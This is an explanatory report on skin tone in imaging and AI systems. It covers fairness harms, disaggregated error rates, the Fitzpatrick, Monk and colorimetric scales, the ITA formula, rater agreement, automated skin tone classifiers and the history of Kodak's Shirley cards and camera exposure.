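# Skin tone in technology platforms and AI systems: bias, measurement and fairness testing

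## What does it mean for a system to treat skin tone unfairly?

Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is, together with its hue. It matters for cameras, photo apps, face recognition systems and image generators because they process or produce pictures of people. Critics say many of these systems work worse for people with darker skin, or depict them worse. In this report, a system treats skin tone unfairly when it gives people worse results, or depicts them worse, depending on how light or dark their skin is. Engineers can cause this without noticing, for example by tuning a camera mostly on light faces.

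### Skin tone, race, ethnicity and colorism

Skin tone is a physical trait that an instrument held against the cheek can measure. Race is a social category that people assign to themselves and each other based on ancestry, appearance and local custom. *Skin Deep* (Barrett et al., 2023), a study of how computer vision researchers label skin tone, points out that each society draws the boundaries between races differently. Ethnicity refers to shared origin, language or culture. US statistics treat "Hispanic" as an ethnicity, for example, and a Hispanic person can have any skin tone.

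Colorism is unequal treatment by lightness of skin, including among people of the same race. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues) cites research that ties perceived skin tone to wages, schooling and health within minority groups in the United States. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that found such discrimination among African Americans, Latin Americans and Asians. American employment law treats skin tone separately from race, forbidding discrimination by both race and "color". *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination*, guidance from the EEOC, the US agency that handles such complaints, says the two overlap but are "not synonymous", and that color discrimination can happen between people of the same race.

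Race and skin tone overlap a lot, which is why people so often substitute one for the other. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the faces of 345 volunteers in Maryland with a colormeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and reads its colour. Someone guessing from lightness alone whether a volunteer identified as Black or White would have been wrong about one time in ten. Some researchers treat race and skin tone as the same thing. Of the 50 computer vision papers that Barrett et al. reviewed, four used racial words as their skin tone categories, and one of those sorted skin into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

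A test by race can miss a difference by skin tone. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, asked three image generators for portraits of people with a given job, home town or surname. An AI model sorted the results by apparent race, and separate software measured how light the facial skin was on the L* scale, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among the pictures sorted as Black, the average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast. An auditor who only counted Black people would have scored a picture from any of the three the same. Yet the spread between the generators is wider than the 13 points that separated the average Black from the average White volunteer in photographs taken by Howard and colleagues. (The two teams selected skin pixels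 in different ways, so the comparison is rough.)

Grouping faces by skin tone can also hide differences in error rates between populations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that on the better-quality photographs, the algorithms most often confused two different people when those people came from West Africa, East Africa or East Asia, and least often when they came from Eastern Europe. The rates could differ by a factor of 100 between countries. If a tester had divided the same faces into lighter and darker halves, many East Asian faces would have been in the lighter half with the Eastern European ones, and the average for that half would have hidden the gap between them. This example is hypothetical, because NIST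 had country of birth for these photographs but no record of skin tone. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low error rates on East Asian faces, so skin lightness is a poor explanation for other algorithms' high error rates on those faces.

### What a photograph records

Both examples rest on pictures, and a picture does not contain a person's skin tone in any direct way. *BioFaceNet* (2019), a paper on recovering the properties of skin from face photographs, gives the standard equation for the value of one colour channel in a pixel:

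$$i_c = \int_0^\infty E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the light that falls on the face at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ is the share of that light the skin reflects, and $S_c$ is the sensitivity of the camera in channel $c$ (red, green or blue). The camera then adjusts exposure, colour balance and contrast, and of all these factors only $R$ is a property of the person.

A pixel records the strength of the light multiplied by the share that the skin reflects, so different skin tones can produce the same pixel value. Skin that reflects 20% of the light under a lamp of strength 100 sends 20 units to the camera, and so does skin that reflects 40% under a lamp of strength 50. Software has to estimate the skin tone from the rest of the scene or from the faces its developers trained it on. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026), a study of turning photographs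 into 3D characters, describes the typical mistake, in which the software interprets dark skin as lighter skin that is poorly lit.

An image therefore shows apparent skin tone, which can differ greatly from a person's actual skin tone. Howard and colleagues photographed their volunteers in one room, under the same office lighting, with a range of cameras. The measured lightness of a single person's face still varied by 38 or 39 points on average between photographs, three times the 13-point gap between the racial groups. Differences between cameras accounted for much of this variation. With one camera and a correction for the grey background, measurements from the photographs closely matched the colormeter readings.

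In a study of images, "dark-skinned" can mean that a person has dark skin or that their face looks dark in the image. Someone who complains that a camera makes her look grey is complaining about the difference between her actual skin tone and her apparent skin tone in the picture. A picture of someone who never existed has only an apparent skin tone.

### Four tasks

What counts as a mistake depends on what the system is for.

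| Task | Examples | What a tester can check the output against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing a face or skin | Finding a face in a webcam picture, estimating age, spotting a skin disease | A known fact about the person or the picture |
| Matching two faces | Unlocking a phone, searching a police database | Whether both photos show the same person |
| Rendering a real person | Phone cameras, portrait editors, avatars made from a photo | The person, or the source photo |
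| Generating a person who does not exist | "A person who works as a lawyer" | The request, if it mentions skin tone |

People regularly confuse face analysis with face matching. Analysis software that guesses gender sorts a single photograph into a fixed category, male or female. Matching, or face recognition, compares two photographs and needs no categories. Grother and colleagues complain that critics kept citing two studies of gender classification, including *Gender Shades*, as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. Even Barrett et al., who are careful about race and skin tone, describe *Gender Shades* as an evaluation of face recognition.

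Image generation differs from the other cases because no single picture can have the wrong skin tone if the prompt asked only for a lawyer. Only a large batch can look skewed, and judging that requires some idea of what the mix of skin tones should be. Mucher and colleagues compare their batches with US census figures but decline to say that matching the census would be fair. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a generator that reproduced that share would be accurate but would also reflect a history of exclusion.

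### Four harms

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five broad categories. Four kinds of harm from that literature matter most for skin tone.

The plainest kind of unfairness is a product that works less well for people with some skin tones than for others. During the pandemic, universities and schools used webcam software to monitor students taking exams at home. Barrett et al. recount that students with darker complexions had to shine extra light on their faces because the software was not detecting them.

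*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) distinguishes harms that deprive people of opportunities or resources from representational harms, which affect what people believe about a group and so its standing in society. How often a representational harm occurs is a poor guide to how serious it is. Shelby and colleagues give the example of software that tags pictures of people as animals, which they connect to a long history of dehumanising talk about Black and Indigenous people. A photo app could do this once in ten million pictures and its error rate would barely change.

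People can also be absent from images, or present in altered form. In tests by Mucher and colleagues, Imagen 4 Fast showed a smaller share of Black people than the census did for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), a survey of press coverage and research, found media accounts of image tools that lightened darker-skinned subjects a little more with each prompt. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) treats both absence and alteration as omission, since giving a group the features of a dominant one removes it almost as surely as leaving it out. An edit can lighten someone's skin without changing their apparent race, which is presumably why *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a test of three photo editors, scores changes in skin tone and race separately.

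Lost opportunity and wrongful suspicion are the gravest harms. Oladeji (2026), in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*, reports the case of Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, who says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children because of a face recognition error. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. These cases show how much harm a false match can do, but they can't by themselves show that skin tone made one more likely. That would require error rates for everyone the police searched for, both light-skinned and dark-skinned. The software is also rarely the only failure. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes a string of these arrests to faulty use of face recognition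 and a lack of investigative rigor.

A single failure can cause several of these harms at once. If exam software cannot detect a student's face, she receives worse service, and if she misses the exam as a result, she also loses an opportunity.

### Errors, thresholds and averages

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it. A false positive, or false match, occurs when the system reports that two different people are the same person. A false negative, or false non-match, occurs when it fails to link two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless every pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than every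 pair of different people.

Grother and colleagues stress that most operators apply one threshold to everyone. But if an algorithm gives pairs of strangers from one group higher scores than pairs of strangers from another, more of them will exceed the same threshold, and that group will suffer more false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of test results, shows these differences. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produce a false match overall, then lists the highest and lowest false match rates for particular groups.

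Whom an error harms depends on how the system is used. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, she has to try again, whereas a false positive lets a stranger in. In a search of a police database, a false positive gives detectives the name of an innocent person. Some investigators set the match threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and avoiding a false identification depends entirely on the officer who reviews them.

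An overall error rate can be accurate and still hide a much higher error rate for one group. For example, a face detector of the kind used in exam software might miss 1% of 900 light-skinned faces and 20% of 100 dark-skinned faces. Its overall miss rate would be 2.9%.

$$\frac{900 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.20}{1000} = \frac{9 + 20}{1000} = 2.9\%$$

The overall miss rate looks low because light-skinned faces make up nine tenths of the test, which keeps it close to the light-skinned rate. Dark-skinned faces still account for 20 of the 29 misses. The overall rate depends partly on the mix of faces in the test. With 500 faces of each kind, the same detector would miss 10.5% of them.

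The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, reporting results separately for each group instead of as one average. It reveals differences only between the groups the tester chose to compare, so splitting results by race and splitting them by skin tone can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Disaggregated evaluation can also reverse a decision. Suppose a rival detector misses 3% of faces in both groups. Its overall miss rate is 3.0%, compared with 2.9% for the first detector, so a school that compared only averages would buy the first one. But choosing the rival would reduce a dark-skinned student's chance of going undetected from 20% to 3%.

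## How is skin tone measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Testers must assign a skin tone to every face before they can report results by skin tone, and labeling mistakes change those results. Suppose a face detector misses 1% of 900 light-skinned faces and 20% of 100 dark-skinned ones, but someone labels 30 of the dark-skinned faces as light and 30 of the light-skinned faces as dark. If the detector misses the mislabeled faces at the same rates as other faces of their true skin tone, the measured miss rates become 1.6% for light skin and 14.3% for dark skin. The measured gap shrinks by a third even though the detector hasn't changed.

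A colormeter gives the most reliable reading, but the person being measured must be present. Researchers who have only photographs use skin types from dermatology, shade charts, formulas applied to pixels or, more recently, neural networks.

### Fitzpatrick skin types

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his skin types in 1975 to help doctors who treated skin disorders with ultraviolet light choose a dose that would not burn the patient. Doctors asked how the patient's skin reacted to the sun. The original four types covered only white patients, and Fitzpatrick added types V and VI, for darker skin, in 1988. Someone of type I burns easily and never tans, while someone of type VI never burns. Schumann and colleagues point out that doctors considered the patient's hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as skin colour.

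According to Howard and colleagues, *Gender Shades* in 2018 was the first study to use Fitzpatrick skin types as a stand-in for lighter and darker skin when testing an algorithm. Many later studies did the same. Google relied largely on the same scale for its photo software until 2022, and emoji skin tones are also based on it. In the computer vision studies, raters usually looked at a photograph and picked one of six levels from light to dark, without anyone asking the people in the photographs about sunburn. Howard's co-author Arun Vemury, who directs a biometrics centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, objects to calling such ratings Fitzpatrick types.

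Even the proper questionnaire is a poor guide to skin colour. Howard and colleagues gave it to their Maryland volunteers and compared the answers with colormeter readings. Measured lightness changed relatively little from one type to the next, and a volunteer's type was more closely related to self-reported race than to lightness. Some people don't fit any type. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which the standard definitions could classify only 42% of an ethnically diverse group.

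Raters who treat the six Fitzpatrick types as colours avoid the questions about sunburn, but the scale still has more levels for light skin than for dark skin. With so few dark levels, a tester could easily miss that a system works on medium-brown skin but fails on the darkest skin.

### The Monk Skin Tone scale

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, designed the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, and Google released it in 2022. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Google's *A closer look at the research to help AI see more skin tones* describes ten as a compromise. Makeup brands sell 40 shades or more, but raters would struggle to sort photographs reliably into that many.

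Monk chose the shades in his scale to cover the variation within and between ethnic groups in North and South America. Google's team rejected the simplest method, spacing the colours evenly between light and dark brown, because that would ignore how colorism has affected different communities. The scale is available as shaded spheres for people who rate photographs and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values.

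Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about the Fitzpatrick scale, the MST scale and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty makeup. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale the least inclusive, especially if they had darker skin, belonged to an ethnic minority or were women. There was no statistically meaningful difference in how inclusive they found the MST scale and the Fenty range, which has four times as many shades.

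Monk and members of the Google team that worked on the scale co-authored the survey, so an independent repeat would be welcome. The survey also measured only whether people felt represented. Monk describes the aim as "giving people something they can see themselves in", which makes sense for a product that lets users choose their own shade, but people can feel represented by a scale that records their skin colour inaccurately.

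Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, tested accuracy by asking roughly 1,750 volunteers to choose the swatch that best matched their own skin and comparing its colour with a colormeter reading. The volunteers used the MST scale and the new ten-shade Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale, which the team had built from 2,517 earlier colormeter readings. The CST shades descend in equal steps of lightness, and each has the redness and yellowness typical of real skin at that lightness.

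Volunteers picked more accurate colours with the CST scale than with the MST scale. With either scale, their choices usually differed from the measured colour by more than 3.5 units, the average difference between the left and right sides of a person's face. The test favoured the CST scale, though, because the laboratory that ran it had also designed that scale, using the same kind of instrument that took the measurements in the test. Cook and colleagues complain that the method behind the MST colours is not public, although Schumann and colleagues refer to a white paper by Monk on how he developed the scale.

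### Individual typology angle

Software can do without a chart and compute a number from the skin pixels. Most such measures use a colour system called L\*a\*b\*, which adds two colour values to the lightness scale L\*: a\* runs from green to red, and b\* from blue to yellow. The most common measure for skin, the individual typology angle (ITA), combines L\* and b\*:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

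On a graph with b\* along the bottom and L\* up the side, ITA is the angle of a line drawn from the point (0, 50) to the colour of the skin. Skin with an L\* above 50 has a positive angle, and darker skin has a negative one. Multiplying by 180/π converts the angle to degrees. The usual categories are:

| ITA | Category |
| --- | --- |
| Above 55° | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
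| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

Researchers who need only two groups often call everything above 28° light and everything else dark, a shortcut described in *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023).

Suppose a photograph shows a face with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 18. Its ITA is about 40°, which is intermediate:

$$\arctan\left(\frac{65 - 50}{18}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi} \approx 40^\circ$$

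Now someone photographs the same face in dimmer light, and L\* drops to 55. For simplicity, let b\* stay the same:

$$\arctan\left(\frac{55 - 50}{18}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi} \approx 16^\circ$$

The face is now classified as tan, and a researcher who uses two groups would move this person from the light group to the dark group. A change of ten points in L\* is only about a quarter of the variation that Howard and colleagues found between photographs of one person.

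ITA has problems even in perfect light. Its inventors developed it to study how white people's skin tans. Cook and colleagues object that it leaves out redness and that nobody has given a theoretical reason for the 50 in the formula. Its categories also distinguish poorly between dark skin tones. The four darkest of the ten evenly spaced CST shades all count as "dark", so a researcher who reports only categories cannot see differences among people with those skin tones. Reporting the angle itself would preserve those differences.

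### One person, 150 photographs

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two American universities, shows how lighting can distort these measurements. Software assigned a skin type from I to VI to each of 150 photographs of one African American person. Most of the ratings fell between I and III, the light half of the scale, because the photographs were overexposed and the software treated bright highlights on the forehead, nose and cheeks as light skin.

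The photographs came from a collection of mugshot-style pictures with a standard grey background, which made it possible to correct their colours. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) describe the method in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*. Software finds the background, averages its red, green and blue values, and calculates the multiplier that would bring each average to 119, the standard value for that grey. It then applies these multipliers to the whole picture. If the background averages 170 in all three colours, the multiplier is 0.7, and a value of 190 on the cheek becomes 133.

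After this correction, most of the 150 ratings fell between III and V, which is a big improvement but still covers half the scale for a single person. There was no colormeter reading to check them against. The review calls the corrected ratings "likely" more accurate partly because one would expect an African American person to have darker skin, so it uses race to check a measurement that was supposed to replace race.

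Most photographs have no grey background. Schumann and colleagues tried a simpler method on ordinary pictures, averaging the colour of the skin pixels and choosing the nearest MST swatch. The results were inaccurate, partly because the software often picked out the wrong pixels, particularly on dark skin. They were still inaccurate when a person cropped a patch of bare skin by hand, and the team advises against the method.

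Measurement errors can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose performance depended on skin lightness and not on race. When they used noisy estimates of lightness, their statistical analysis could wrongly attribute differences in performance to race. This happens because race is correlated with lightness, and if the measurements are noisy enough, race predicts a person's true lightness better than the measurements do.

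### Should tests measure hue as well?

Thong and colleagues argue that lightness alone leaves out too much. They measure L\* together with the hue angle, which shows whether skin is redder or yellower:

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

A higher hue angle means yellower skin, and one proposed cutoff between red and yellow is 55°. Two faces with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 18 both have an ITA of 40°. If one has an a\* of 10 and the other an a\* of 15, their hue angles are 61° and 50°, so the first counts as yellow and the second as red, even though their ITA is the same.

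The difference matters for checking whether a dataset is diverse. In CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, Thong and colleagues classed 26% of the faces as dark, meaning an L\* of 60 or less. Only 6% were both dark and yellow. In another popular collection, FFHQ, the figures were 34% and 5%. A developer could balance light and dark faces in either collection by adding dark ones and still have very few that were both dark and yellow.

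Hue can also affect how well software works. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the CelebAMask-HQ faces redder without changing their lightness, then ran Microsoft's smile detector on them. Its accuracy on faces that were not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. Making the faces lighter instead reduced accuracy to 76.4%. These results suggest that testing by lightness alone would have missed a weakness. They don't show whether hue matters more than lightness, because there is no obvious way to equate the size of a change in redness with that of a change in lightness.

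Lightness may still matter more than hue for how people are treated. Branigan, Nunez and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone*, found that lightness predicted people's expectations of discrimination more strongly and consistently than redness or yellowness did. Hue is also no easier to measure from an uncontrolled photograph, because a warm lamp makes everyone look yellower. Hue seems worth measuring as well as lightness, but it is not a replacement.

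### How far do human raters agree?

Unlike a formula, human raters can see that a room is dark and allow for it. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, about 1,500 people rated pictures of eight volunteers, each photographed with three different cameras. The raters seemed to correct for some of the colour differences between the pictures, but their ratings also showed biases related to race and other factors.

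Raters often disagree even about good photographs. Krishnapriya and colleagues had three people sort 1,949 mugshot-style pictures of African American men into six levels. All three chose the same level for only a third of the pictures. Showing them an example face for each level made them no more consistent, and correcting the colours helped only slightly. Any two raters were within one level of each other at least 89% of the time, but that is easy to achieve when the scale has only six levels and hardly any of the men fell into the lightest two.

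Software based on ITA came within one level of the raters' consensus for about 96% of the photographs and matched it exactly for about 55%. To get this result, the team had to replace the standard ITA boundaries with ones that suited these photographs. It's unclear whether the new boundaries would work on other photographs.

Schumann and colleagues tested raters on the ten-shade MST scale. Their dataset, MST-E, contains 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten shades. All the pictures of each person were taken within four hours, so nobody had time to tan, but the lighting, poses and expressions vary. Monk decided which shade each person had, and the team treated his choice as the correct answer.

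Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States each rated a well-lit and a poorly lit picture of 18 of these people. The median Indian rating was within one shade of Monk's for 89% of the pictures, and the median American rating for 83%. For one person Monk had rated as shade 6, the Indian photographers tended to choose 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. Ratings from the two countries differed by a statistically significant amount for three of the 36 pictures, which is weak evidence that the countries differ, because chance alone would produce about two.

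A larger experiment gave much stronger evidence of the regional difference. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated the MST-E photographs, with five people per country rating each one. Annotators within a country agreed well, but ratings differed systematically between countries. The same pattern appeared when they rated 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs from the web. When the MST-E ratings from all five countries were pooled, the median was within one shade of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. The pooled ratings were as close to his for poorly lit pictures as for well-lit ones.

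On this evidence, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per picture, two from each of five regions, whereas most researchers collect three. One per region is probably enough if the lighting is good. They also suggest that a company whose product serves one region might do better to hire raters from that region. That makes sense if skin tone matters because of how other people see it, but two companies following this advice could give the same face different shades. "Accurate" here means close to the judgement of the scale's designer, since nobody took colormeter readings of the 19 people.

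Barrett and colleagues tested how task design affects ratings. Their 165 American annotators, 78% of them White, marked a range on a sliding scale instead of choosing one shade. This let the team distinguish an annotator's own uncertainty, shown by a wide range, from disagreement between annotators, shown by ranges in different places. Some annotators saw Fitzpatrick colours under the slider and others saw MST colours. The team also varied whether the colours ran from light to dark or from dark to light, and whether the pictures were portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions, which showed part of a face at most.

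Annotators agreed more about portraits than about the medical photographs. Neither the choice of scale nor its direction made a significant difference to agreement. Individual annotators were surer when the colours ran from dark to light, generally giving narrower ranges.

The portraits may have produced more agreement for a bad reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a face gives annotators clues about race and ethnicity, which they then use to judge skin tone. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the race people perceived in a greyscale face influenced how light they thought it was. If annotators share the same assumptions about what Black and White people look like, they will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. (The medical photographs also showed diseased skin, which may be harder to rate anyway.)

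Readers often can't tell from a published study whether its skin tone measurements are reliable. Of the 50 computer vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine gave a detailed description of how they labelled skin tone, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone.

### Can software do the rating?

Collecting ten human ratings per picture is expensive for a dataset of a million faces. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) tried to train software to assign MST shades instead. The licences for MST-E and other MST datasets forbid using them for training, so the team collected 42,313 images of 3,564 people from existing face collections. One expert assigned a shade to every person, and two more people independently rated 1,000 of them, 100 for each shade.

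The raters chose exactly the same shade only 38.8% of the time, but came within one shade 88% of the time. Yet the team also reports an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement, of 0.94 out of a possible 1. These figures are compatible because the correlation depends on how varied the people are. Roughly, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance of rating errors}}$$

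A high correlation between raters' scores shows that they can tell light skin from dark skin, but they may still be unable to tell shade 5 from shade 6. Suppose people are spread evenly over ten shades, so that the variance between them is 8.25, and raters are typically off by about one shade, so that the variance of their errors is 1. The correlation between two raters' scores is then 8.25/9.25, or 0.89. If the same raters make errors of the same size on people spread evenly over shades 4 to 6, the variance between people is only 0.67 and the correlation falls to 0.40.

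Matias and colleagues compared three kinds of software. Their classical method counts the colours in the skin pixels and passes the counts to a simple classifier. LabNet is an older type of neural network. SkinToneNet, their own model, is a vision transformer, a newer type that processes the whole photograph. The table shows how often each identified the right shade, followed by how often it came within one shade. The team trained all three on its own dataset, so the training data did not include MST-E or Casual Conversations v2.

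| Method | Own dataset | MST-E | Casual Conversations v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 10% / 28% | 10% / 28% | 10% / 28% |
| Classical method | 34% / 72% | 14% / 40% | 13% / 11% |
| LabNet | 36% / 79% | 25% / 63% | 16% / 47% |
| SkinToneNet | 43% / 87% | 40% / 86% | 26% / 71% |

On its own dataset, SkinToneNet comes within one shade of the labelled shade about as often as two human raters come within one shade of each other. The classical method fails on unfamiliar photographs, where it tends to assign everyone one of a few common shades.

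These results come from tests on people whom the software had not seen in training. The team also tried the easier and more common arrangement, in which photographs of the same person can appear in both training and testing. The classical method then scored 89% and SkinToneNet 91%, averaged over the ten shades. The same trained versions scored only 17% and 36% on new people, apparently because they had learned to recognise individuals and recall their shades. Earlier papers that reported accuracies as high as 99% may have made the same mistake, so their testing methods are worth checking.

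SkinToneNet came within one shade 90% of the time when given the whole photograph and 76% when given only the skin, on a score that gives rare shades extra weight. Matias and colleagues think it uses the surroundings to estimate the lighting, as a person would. But it may also be recognising which collection a photograph came from. One collection of African faces supplied most of the people with the darkest shades, while two others supplied mainly shades 3 and 4, so the background or camera could indicate the shade. This can't be the whole explanation, because SkinToneNet did well on MST-E, but it may partly explain the weaker result on Casual Conversations v2.

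### Which measure suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| Estimating how easily someone burns | Fitzpatrick questionnaire |
| Testing a system on volunteers in a laboratory | Colormeter readings of L\*, a\* and b\* |
| Comparing photographs from one camera with a grey background | L\* and hue angle, after colour correction |
| Labelling ordinary photographs for a fairness test | MST ratings from about ten people in several regions |
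| Describing a very large dataset | Software such as SkinToneNet, after checking a sample by hand |
| Letting users choose their own skin tone | MST scale, or a longer range of shades |

Both people and software are often off by one shade on the MST scale, so testers should be careful about where they divide it. If they compare shades 1 to 5 with shades 6 to 10, a one-shade error can move someone from the light group to the dark group. Comparing shades 1 to 3 with shades 8 to 10 prevents this, but testers would still need to report the middle shades separately, or a system that fails on medium-brown skin would pass the test.

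The right way to measure skin tone in AI-generated pictures depends on the question. L\* measures how light the face is in the picture, whereas a human rater estimates the person's skin tone in ordinary light. If a generator drew a dark-skinned woman in bright sunshine, the two methods would give different results without either being wrong. An auditor should use human raters to check whether a generator depicts dark-skinned people, and both methods to check whether it tends to draw them in flattering or unflattering light.

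## How did film, cameras, emoji and filters come to favour light skin?

Photography and emoji, like the Fitzpatrick scale, catered to light skin first and darker skin later. Designers chose a default that suited light skin, and most changes came after people complained or a company saw a new market. Kodak's film is the best-known case, although much of what people repeat about it comes from one researcher's interviews.

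### Film and the Shirley card

In the days of colour film, most people took their rolls to a photo lab, where a machine printed the pictures. Kodak supplied many of these machines, and technicians had to calibrate each one before using it. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* describes the routine. Kodak sent the lab a finished print of a woman next to some colour swatches, and its negative. Technicians printed the negative and adjusted the machine until the result looked like Kodak's print. Then they ran customers' film through it, hundreds of rolls a day.

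For decades every woman on these cards was white, and some cards carried the word "NORMAL". People in the trade called them Shirley cards after the first model. According to the podcast, she was Shirley Page, a Kodak employee, and the card dates from the 1950s. Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Montreal who did much of the research on the cards, dates it to the 1940s and is less sure who the model was.

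A technician could change the settings for a customer with darker skin, but this rarely happened because one-hour labs competed on speed and low prices. The card was only part of the problem. In *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016), Roth recalls first hearing of the problem in 1995 from a man who had bought a Kodak lab. Whatever settings he tried, dark skin came out muddy, ashen or so black that only the eyes and teeth showed any detail. If no printer setting helped, some of the detail was probably missing from the negative.

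Film can record detail only within a limited span of brightness, called its dynamic range. Suppose a film has a dynamic range of 16 to 1. In a class photograph, the brightest spot on a light-skinned child's forehead sends 80 units of light to the camera, while a dark-skinned child's face ranges from 30 units on the forehead to 2 under the chin. If the photographer exposes the film to keep detail at 80, everything below 5 turns black, and the darker face loses the shadows that give it shape. If he exposes it to keep detail at 2, everything above 32 turns white, and the lighter face loses its features. A separate portrait of the dark-skinned child would work, because 30 to 2 is only 15 to 1.

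Kodak had a contract for school graduation photographs in its home town of Rochester, New York, and in the 1950s parents complained about the pictures. According to Roth, darker-skinned children had no visible facial contours when they shared a frame with lighter-skinned children, who came out overexposed. Pictures of one child at a time were much better, because the photographer could compensate for that child's skin tone.

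Skilled photographers routinely compensated for film's limitations. Gordon Parks made celebrated pictures of Black life with the materials of his day, and Everard Williams Jr., a photography teacher who worked in a one-hour lab in the 1980s, told 99% Invisible that lighting and exposure could make up for film's weakness in the shadows. So the film could record dark skin well, but only with knowledge and equipment that a family with a cheap camera didn't have.

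Roth goes further and argues that Kodak initially designed its film to favour lighter skin. Her evidence is what Kodak staff told her, not chemical formulas or test results. At first they insisted that reason and physics dictated the design, but in the late 1990s important figures in the industry began to acknowledge that cultural choices had played a part. The two positions can be reconciled, because physics limits the range of any film, but a company still decides which tones to protect and how much to spend on widening the range.

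### Did chocolate and furniture improve the film?

The most repeated part of the story is that Kodak ignored parents' complaints and acted only when businesses complained. In Roth's account, a chocolate company couldn't get advertising pictures that distinguished milk chocolate from dark, and furniture makers had the same problem with light and dark wood. Kodak executives told her that these businesses' complaints, in the mid-1960s and 1970s, led the company to widen the range of browns in its film. Earl Kage, a former manager of Kodak's research studios, told her he knew of nobody at the time who had treated photographing Black skin as a serious problem.

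This evidence comes from former insiders recalling events decades later. The podcast repeats the story but relies on Roth, so it doesn't independently confirm her account. Neither version names the companies. Roth also mentions other motives, including Kodak's wish to break into the Japanese market, which its rival Fuji dominated. It seems reasonable to believe that commercial complaints helped, but not that they were the only cause.

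In the early 1980s Kodak released Vericolor III, the first new film that Roth describes, for wedding photographers, who had to capture a white gown and a black tuxedo in one picture. In the 1990s the company launched Gold Max for ordinary consumers and promoted it as able to photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects that the phrase was a coded way to tell customers with darker skin that the film would suit them, without admitting that earlier films hadn't.

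Kodak also produced reference cards in 1996 and 1997 that showed a Black, a White and an Asian woman together. All three had rather pale complexions. Labs were slow to adopt the cards, probably because they were used to the old ones.

Television had the same problem. Crews at the American network NBC used to adjust their cameras on a live model, who was always white. Whoopi Goldberg and the much paler interviewer Barbara Walters needed such different settings that, for a while, crews filmed them with separate cameras and merged the pictures. In the early 1990s, a team at the Dutch company Philips built a prototype camera that stored separate settings for darker and lighter skin, so one camera could handle both in the same shot. This addressed the problem more directly than a new reference card did.

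### Automatic exposure and white balance

Digital cameras made it easier to photograph dark skin, partly because they can record a wider range of brightness than consumer film. They also automated decisions that photographers and lab technicians used to make. Automatic exposure sets the overall brightness, often so that the scene averages to a medium grey. If a dark face is in front of a pale wall, this may leave the face too dark. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light and corrects for it, so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow lamp. If it treats brown skin as a tint from warm light, the skin may turn grey or blue.

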